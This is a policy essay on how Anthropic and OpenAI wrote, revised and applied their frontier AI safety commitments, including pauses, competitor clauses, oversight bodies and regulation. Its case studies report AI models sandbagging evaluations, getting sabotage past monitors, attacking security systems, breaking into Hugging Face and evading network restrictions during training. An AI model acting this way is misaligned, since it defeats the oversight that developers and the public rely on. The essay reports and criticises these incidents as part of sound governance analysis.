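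A company that finds its override too burdensome can rewrite the rule instead. Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risk acceptably low. GovAI explains that this implied Anthropic would pause if a model reached the next capability level before the required safeguards were ready.

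Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened it. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

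Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pause language. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

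In its announcement of the change, Anthropic added that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought that would undermine the policy's intent.

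The collective action argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose the rival in the example launches an equally flawed model a month later. If the danger is misuse, the first company's delay protects the public for only that month, because criminals can then use the rival's model. The delay prevents about $240 million of expected damage, far less than it costs. But if the danger is that a model will escape or sabotage its developer's work, each dangerous model adds to the total risk, so one company's pause prevents most of the harm its own model would have caused, whatever the rival does.

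The argument also assumes that rivals won't follow a good example. Amodei himself believes that they often do. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account and concerns practices in general, but if rivals also copy pauses, a company that pauses alone loses less than the table suggests.

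Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, which he has defended at length. He says he wanted these policies to push companies into building better safeguards and to give regulators something to work from, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He thinks the policies did some of that. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

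For the next levels, Karnofsky thought the policy had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build defences against state-backed attackers in that time without stopping development, possibly for years. That prospect gives a company an incentive to decide that its model falls just short of a threshold. He also expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. He accepted that such a pause might one day be right, but he didn't trust himself to say in advance when.

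There is an incentive to explain away a threshold, but Anthropic could have addressed it without removing the consequence. It could have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, or replaced a pause of several years with smaller steps. Either change would have kept some link between the finding and the decision.

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the old policy as binding. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that it would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that he couldn't recall hearing such promises himself, but he wished the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. GovAI concludes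 that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

Defenders of the change can point out that the policy had always openly allowed Anthropic to amend it. But this also supports the critics, who argue that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came, and that the text never stated this crucial condition.

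A promise can still have value if the company can amend it. Amending the old policy took a board decision and a public explanation, and Anthropic lost some trust. It matters more whether an amendment can apply to a case the company already foresees. This one could, since Anthropic's leaders thought they might cross the thresholds within two years. If the change had needed a year to take effect, the old commitment would still have applied in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based that judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The old policy had a similar threshold, so Anthropic might soon have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, invoke the escape clause or pause.

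According to GovAI, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last option, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the overall risk.

But that temptation exists under the new policy too, and an escape clause leaves the rule in place for the next model, an advantage GovAI doesn't discuss. METR's original proposal for such policies would also have discouraged developers from using the clause, by requiring any developer that invoked it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

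### Competitor clauses

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. Now, as GovAI points out, it starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic's starting point determines how strong its safeguards are.

The three clauses are in an appendix to Anthropic's policy. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the automated research threshold.

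| Scenario | Anthropic's commitment | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead | How capable every competitor's unreleased models are |
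| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does | How good the competitors' internal safeguards are, and what Anthropic knows about them |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | How well both companies' safeguards work, and what they cost |

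None of the clauses requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in the payoff table. The second clause also doesn't apply if even one competitor lacks good safeguards. If there are four relevant competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, the clause would apply only 41 percent of the time.

An outsider could rarely tell whether a clause applied. Anthropic said in November that it had met the automated research threshold, but it based this partly on expectations about future models, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it satisfies even the first half of the first scenario. The other half depends on what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have in their laboratories, and on what Anthropic knows about it. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to announce when it thinks a clause applies, or when it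 has considered one and decided it doesn't.

Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure. Karnofsky says the clauses signal the company's intentions, and thinks they have little upside or downside. He resisted anything stricter because a promise to pause even without proof that competitors were behaving well could commit Anthropic to a very damaging course that nobody thought wise.

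OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company is rewriting, lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area where another developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

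The public acknowledgement makes this clause much easier to monitor than Anthropic's. An outsider can't check whether OpenAI was right about its rival, but would at least know that OpenAI had lowered a standard. The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer is a weaker protection. If a rival's filters let through 10 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's let through 0.1 percent, OpenAI could relax its limit to 9 percent and still meet that requirement. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk could prevent this.

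Outsiders could check a clause that lets a company relax a restriction only after a public event, such as an outside tester publishing evidence that a rival's released model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards. The clause could also limit how far the company may relax the restriction and require the company to restore it after 90 days unless the tester repeats the finding. A company relying on this clause would sometimes miss a real threat from a rival's secret model, which is a reason to keep a separate emergency override.

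### Who can say no

A company's competitor clause, its ordinary decisions and its exceptions all depend on who has the authority to refuse. At Anthropic, most people who review a decision can't block it.

| Person or body | Can it block a decision? |
|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes. They make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. |
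| Board of directors | Under the policy, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from other developers' models. Otherwise it learns of the decision afterwards. It must also approve changes to the policy. |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | In the same case as the board. Anthropic must consult it about changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent. |
| Outside reviewers | No. They can publish criticism. |
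| European Commission | Yes, for models on the EU market. |
| California and New York | No. Their laws can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework. New York's takes effect in January 2027. |
| US federal government | It has no general power to block a frontier model on safety grounds. |

The board has more power than the policy gives it, because a company's directors can usually replace its chief executive. But that is a drastic way to stop one launch, and directors will hesitate to do it over a disputed test result.

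The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. This affects the board's veto, because someone has to decide whether a case relies heavily on other developers' risks. The two executives could keep the decision themselves by describing those risks as background and basing their case on Anthropic's safeguards. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

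Anthropic has made exceptions harder to hide. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the board hears about the reports every quarter, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep employees quiet about safety. Someone who learns of an unrecorded override can therefore report it, but only after it has happened.

Requiring several approvals for an override would help more. Suppose three bodies each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous launch. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve is under 3 percent. In practice, they would read the same report and make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Each extra approval also makes it more likely that someone will refuse a justified request. That could be a serious problem for ordinary decisions, but overrides should be rare, and a wrong refusal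 only leaves the existing restriction in force.

In the 48-hour case, where a bad drill result switches off the model's network tools, the rule could let the board and an outside trustee restore the tools for 30 days if both agree. They would publish their reasons the same day, and a renewal would need a new drill. The company would also hand over whatever it earned from the tools during the override. It would then gain little commercially from an override, but could still restore the tools if, say, hospitals depended on them.

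### Enforcement from outside

A company can undo any arrangement it has made with itself, and in the United States most outside checks are also voluntary so far. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) say amounts to self-policing in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They add that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

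The Accord now has some deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the December deadline, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor has found anything serious or whether the company has acted on it. A company that misses a deadline will have broken a promise to the president, which may be embarrassing but isn't illegal.

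The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts before then has to use the company's own standards and may find it hard to be stricter later.

Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the evaluators to the Federal Reserve's on-site bank examiners.

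Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found some of its weaknesses but did too little about them. Embedded evaluators could notice an ignored alert or a secret override much sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. But unless they can stop the activity or report it to someone who can, they may only document a bad decision in detail without preventing it.

Amodei's larger proposal would give the government that power. In June he wrote that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. By November he had extended the proposal to training. According to Parekh, official examiners would test frontier models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process meant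 to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

He also wants a qualified agency to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Deutscher. In September he suggested capping computing power for capabilities research as an alternative, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a model even if no disaster was imminent.

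OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day that also calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that it specifies no government role or enforcement. In the payoff table, each company still has a $2 billion incentive to break such a promise. A law that also stopped the rival would bring the cost of a delay back towards $500 million.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. His worry about costs is reasonable. If testing and auditing cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Lawmakers could exempt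 companies below a certain size, as California does. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates usually reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. An exemption based on what a model can do would address both concerns better than one based on revenue, but someone would have to test the small models first.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and Anthropic has since delayed its next training run by six weeks. Amodei may extend the delay in January if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). But a voluntary delay doesn't restrain other companies, and Anthropic can end it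 at any time. Amodei's answer, which VandeHei and Allen quote, is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all. He points out that Anthropic, the company calling for a slower pace, is currently winning the race. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the thresholds, but a weak argument against a public agency, which would also take the decision away from Anthropic.

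Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has worked out what "pacing" means or how to enforce it, so opponents attack proposals that nobody has made, and policymakers who need something quickly may choose a bad version. Amodei's phrase "corresponding improvements" has this problem, because an agency can't apply it until someone decides which measurement has to improve and by how much.

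A mandatory test may not prevent a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could finish four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted ten models, six could be released without a completed test. A law that barred release until the evaluation was finished would give developers a reason to support a larger budget for CAISI.

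A government's power to block also needs limits. An administration could block a company it dislikes or approve one it favours, and a secret waiver would be as damaging as a secret override inside a company. The agency should therefore have to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and defend its decisions in court, and any waiver it grants should expire.

Investors provide another check on companies that sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the documents for a share offering, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company could face large claims if it stated in those documents that it had never launched a model that failed its safety test, when it had already launched two.

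This helps enforce accurate statements but does less to enforce promises about the future. A company can protect itself by warning investors that its policy may change. Courts also tend to dismiss vague assurances as sales talk, so a company's lawyers will prefer "we take safety seriously" to a limit of 24 hours. Because the law compensates shareholders for losses, they have nothing to sue over if a dangerous launch raises the share price.

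### Joint pauses and antitrust law

Companies could avoid much of the cost of a delay by pausing together, since a rival that has also stopped can't take their customers. But this is risky under US antitrust law, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel.

A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. A company arguing that competition makes AI unsafe would face much the same objection, although courts are generally more tolerant of joint research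 and technical standards.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. These statements don't by themselves prove an agreement. Each company may decide to slow down, even if it expects the others to do the same. The legal risk would be much greater if the companies privately agreed on how long each would wait or who would launch first.

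This favours rules that each company adopts and publishes on its own, with conditions based on its own test results. A competitor clause needs some information about rivals, but the companies don't have to exchange it directly. An outside auditor could tell each company whether the condition was met without revealing rivals' launch dates or technical plans.

A pause required by law avoids most of the antitrust problem. The Defense Production Act offers a narrower route. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. It is uncertain whether a pause in AI development would qualify.

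Even if the law allowed a joint pause, companies would be tempted to cheat. If three companies stopped training and a fourth continued in secret, the fourth could launch first when the pause ended and take the others' customers. A joint pause would therefore also need verified computing records and an agreed response if a company refused to show them.

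## What happened when commitments were tested

So far, the hardest tests of these commitments have taken place inside the companies that wrote them. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to decide how their own policies applied to a particular model or training run. Six such cases are public. They may overstate how well the companies have kept their commitments, because a company that explained away a threshold would have had no reason to announce it.

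### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It reserved this standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 was such a model. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored 63 percent on average and those without it scored 25 percent, according to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing. The groups were small, and writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could acquire the weapon. Still, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger, though it had done so for every earlier model.

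Under the "cannot rule out" standard in Anthropic's policy, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic added filters that block help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to judge whether the evidence ruled out the danger, but the policy had already set the response if it didn't.

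Keeping this commitment was fairly easy because the safeguards were ready and the launch didn't have to wait for them. Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before the launch, it amended the security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer who already works on the systems that process the model weights. There is a decent argument for the change, since few companies of any kind can stop a skilled thief on their own staff. But it came so close to the launch that nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have kept to the original rule.

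No test or date has ended the restriction, and Anthropic's current policy keeps the filters. By February 2026, when the company believed its most powerful models could give the kind of help it had worried about, it had been using the filters with real customers for nine months. This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive.

### A disputed clause in February 2026

OpenAI's first hard case concerned the wording of its *Preparedness Framework*. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI also broke California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

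The dispute was about the model's use inside the company. The Midas Project argued that, under the framework's table of required safeguards, any model rated High for cyberattacks needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI pointed out that the same table describes the risk as concerning models that combine cyberattack capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them. It argued that the requirement didn't apply because it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI accepted that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

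Other parts of the framework favour the stricter reading. In an appendix, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments that can show a model has adequate safeguards against misalignment, and it suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. Listing this argument would make little sense if such a model needed no safeguards. Another table suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in any category. So the framework probably required OpenAI to give a written argument, backed by tests, that the model was too limited to be dangerous on its own. OpenAI's reading did not require this argument, though it might have been easy to produce.

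In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had a High rating, took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during internal testing that lacked the monitoring OpenAI now requires. This made the clause look less like a technicality, though even the stricter reading might not have prevented the incident, because a test isn't obviously a "large-scale internal deployment".

OpenAI seems to have kept to its interpretation. In September, it explained in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its next major model needed safeguards for internal use because of the model's cyber abilities together with its ability to act autonomously.

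A company can avoid most of this trouble by writing every condition into the requirement itself and naming an outsider to decide what it means. OpenAI instead has its Safety Advisory Group make the final decision when it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI slowed down before it suspected that Astra was unusually dangerous. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), it discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed the work case by case to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned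 to release.

The framework didn't require that pause. When safeguards seem not to be working, it requires OpenAI only to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company paused because of what had just happened.

In early August, a few days of tests on Astra gave strong results in programming and cyberattacks. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

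OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the weights. It also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20 percent overhead, to every use of Astra with tools. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the secured systems, with priority given to safety research, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

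That run, for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its suspicion.

| Step | What the April 2025 framework required | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can't rule out Critical (7 August) | Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Judgement, based on test scores and expert opinion |
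| It pauses Astra work that falls short of the new security requirements (7 August) | Extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical | A rule required extra safeguards; OpenAI judged which work could continue |
| It monitors every use of Astra with tools (7 August) | Adequate safeguards, with no particular method | Judgement |
| It restarts the large training run (28 August) | No test specific to restarting a run | Judgement, against new requirements that OpenAI had just written |
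| It rates Astra Critical (1 September) | A decision based on all the available evidence | Judgement |
| It releases Astra (3 September) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A rule required safeguards; OpenAI judged that they were sufficient |

OpenAI followed its framework in adding extra safeguards, but the framework's strictest rule, the instruction to halt development, never took full effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nonetheless described the slowdown as something the framework required, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, also wrote that OpenAI's steps followed its rules.

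The halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI only suspected that Astra had. By 1 September OpenAI believed its safeguards were adequate, so the halt no longer applied. In the 25 days between, Astra's development continued wherever the new controls were in place. OpenAI could fairly answer that it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. Even so, a halt that begins only after the company has finished its investigation and repairs won't stop much. Anthropic's 2025 rule avoided this problem by treating "cannot rule out" as enough.

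Outsiders also can't check whether Astra's safeguards met a Critical standard, because the framework doesn't contain one. Its appendix gives examples only for the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first.

The evidence for the rating came from capability evaluations. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system chosen by experts.

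The evidence for releasing the model was harder to judge, because OpenAI's announcement of 1 September gives test results without the "efficacy threshold", or pass mark, that the framework calls for on each safeguard. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would have failed under a limit like xAI's 1 in 20, since it did not refuse 8.5 percent of the attempts. However, such attempts are much harder to refuse than ordinary requests, and OpenAI has other filters to back up the model.

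OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Testing later models on a past accident is a good approach, but on 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

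OpenAI also disclosed findings that counted against releasing Astra. When testers instructed the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. It was also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI released the model, pointing out that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall.

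Both the release and the internal work relied on this safeguard, and the stress test showed that it had weakened. Under the framework, that result was one consideration among many, whereas a binding rule would have restricted what Astra could do once evasion reached a stated rate, until the monitors improved.

At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The framework lists restricting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard, but OpenAI chose which functions to restrict and for whom.

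Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. In its posts of August and 1 September, OpenAI didn't say who decided or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

Most of the experts quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed the pause. John Strand, who owns a security firm, objected that AI companies had spent over a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards without adopting them, and that they need outside oversight. The record since July supports him. Nick Mo, another security executive, argued that criminals already have similar abilities from models with downloadable weights. That might weaken the case for restricting customers, but it has little bearing on the internal pause, which was also meant to stop Astra from causing harm inside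 OpenAI's systems.

### Two training delays

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. In its safety case for training, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

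OpenAI's 30-minute alert procedure, introduced in August, could explain why the company stopped the run. But the procedure doesn't cover other runs, so the wider pause was a separate decision. OpenAI said it would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more attack testing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day suspension.

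Publishing conditions for resuming was an improvement on promising to resume when ready, but neither condition had a pass mark. OpenAI had also already hardened and attack-tested its research systems during the earlier pause without finding this gap. Kahn concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient. He also reported that the research firm Transluce had found signs of another possible incident on the same weekend, so the known gap may not have been the only one.

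The pause doesn't seem to have affected OpenAI's products. On 29 September, two days before training resumed, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI was putting its most capable public model to new uses while internal work on its most capable models was suspended. This may not be a contradiction, because OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But it shows that a pause in training may do little to restrict later access.

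On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company wanted to use the delay mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

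Anthropic seems to have set the requirement and found the shortfall at about the same time, and its policy didn't oblige it to do either. This makes the delay less like the application of a rule than it looks. Amodei's explanation also doesn't include a measurement that would show when the requirement has been met. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

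Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps, which he hopes to formalise over time. He still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is much harder to meet than any of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

| | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November to January |
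|---|---|---|
| Work affected | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Reason | A security failure | A decision to raise its own standard |
| Condition for resuming | Confirm the repair and do more attack testing | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

After an incident, a company has a specific problem to fix, and even people who want to launch quickly can see why work has stopped. Without an incident, managers have to accept a delay over a harm that hasn't happened. Anthropic's delay therefore shows more restraint, but OpenAI's would have been easier to audit, because an auditor can test whether a particular gap is closed.

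*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged they lose ground to competitors when they slow down. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and one day's trading can't show how much the delay will hurt the company, but the rise is some evidence that a company can announce a delay without alarming its shareholders.

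### Anthropic's November determination

On 10 November, almost three weeks before announcing the delay, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this conclusion on expected progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Zinner traced how the statement changed in the documents for Anthropic's share offering. An earlier version warned that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold. The 10 November version stated that it had, and dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The most important finding under Anthropic's safety policy that year therefore reached the public through a share prospectus, where omitting a material fact can cost a company a lot of money.

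The policy's response to the threshold consists mainly of plans for more oversight and research. Anthropic aims to record critical AI development work and use AI to search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. It wants its internal attack testing to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. It plans to describe its progress and findings in Risk Reports, which are subject to outside review.

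These measures suit the danger, because if AI systems do so much of the research that people lose track of it, better records should help more than a short pause would. But the determination didn't automatically stop or restrict anything. The policy's stricter measures are only recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The determination may have contributed to the training delay, but Amodei didn't mention it when he explained the delay.

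Anthropic may even have found it easier to admit crossing the threshold because the consequences were minor. If the determination had automatically stopped a training run, the company would have had much more reason to wait for firmer data than a forecast. A mild but automatic first consequence would have avoided most of this pressure to wait. For example, Anthropic could have committed to giving an outside evaluator its forecasts within a week of the determination and to not starting a larger training run until the evaluator replied.

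### Where the decisions came from

None of these decisions followed from a scenario or stress test with a consequence fixed in advance. Capability evaluations led to Anthropic's precaution in 2025 and the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI paused in July and September because of incidents. In November, Anthropic's leaders based the determination on forecasts and the delay on their own view of what counted as safe enough.

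Scenarios had some influence earlier, through the thresholds, which describe steps towards an imagined catastrophe, such as a novice getting expert help with a weapon. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the scenarios behind its thresholds. But the evaluations that triggered the restrictions measured what the models could do and couldn't show whether the company's defences would hold.

OpenAI's September pause came closest to an exception. The company's safety case recorded an assumption that safety depended on, and OpenAI stopped the run when that assumption proved false. If the safety case had also specified that a failed assumption must stop all similar training, a binding rule would have required the whole pause. Even then, the pause would have started only after an incident, and a stress test might have found the gap sooner.

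OpenAI had already suggested a suitable test, "canary evaluations", in an appendix to its 2025 framework. In these, a model tries to get past a deliberately weaker version of the company's security controls. If it succeeds, staff have a warning before a more capable model tries the real ones. But OpenAI listed this only as an illustration, and did not say what result it required or what would happen after a bad one. A canary test might have given a warning before July, particularly since earlier models had encountered the weakness that later ones exploited.

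The same version of the framework shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attack testing. The 2023 version had recommended drills at least once a year to rehearse the company's response to a fast-moving emergency. Attack testing may find more technical flaws, but a drill can reveal that nobody is watching the monitors or that nobody has the authority to stop a run.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said after the Hugging Face break-in that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", as Constantin reported. A company that expects to misjudge its models shouldn't let its precautions depend entirely on estimates of what they can do. It can also test its own defences, even when those estimates are wrong.

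Executive judgement sometimes led to cautious decisions. OpenAI's pauses went further than its rules required, and Anthropic delayed a training run that it could have started. The written rules constrained both companies less than they appeared to. Anthropic had loosened its security standard eight days before applying it. OpenAI interpreted the disputed clause in its own favour and released Astra under a framework that it had already decided to rewrite.

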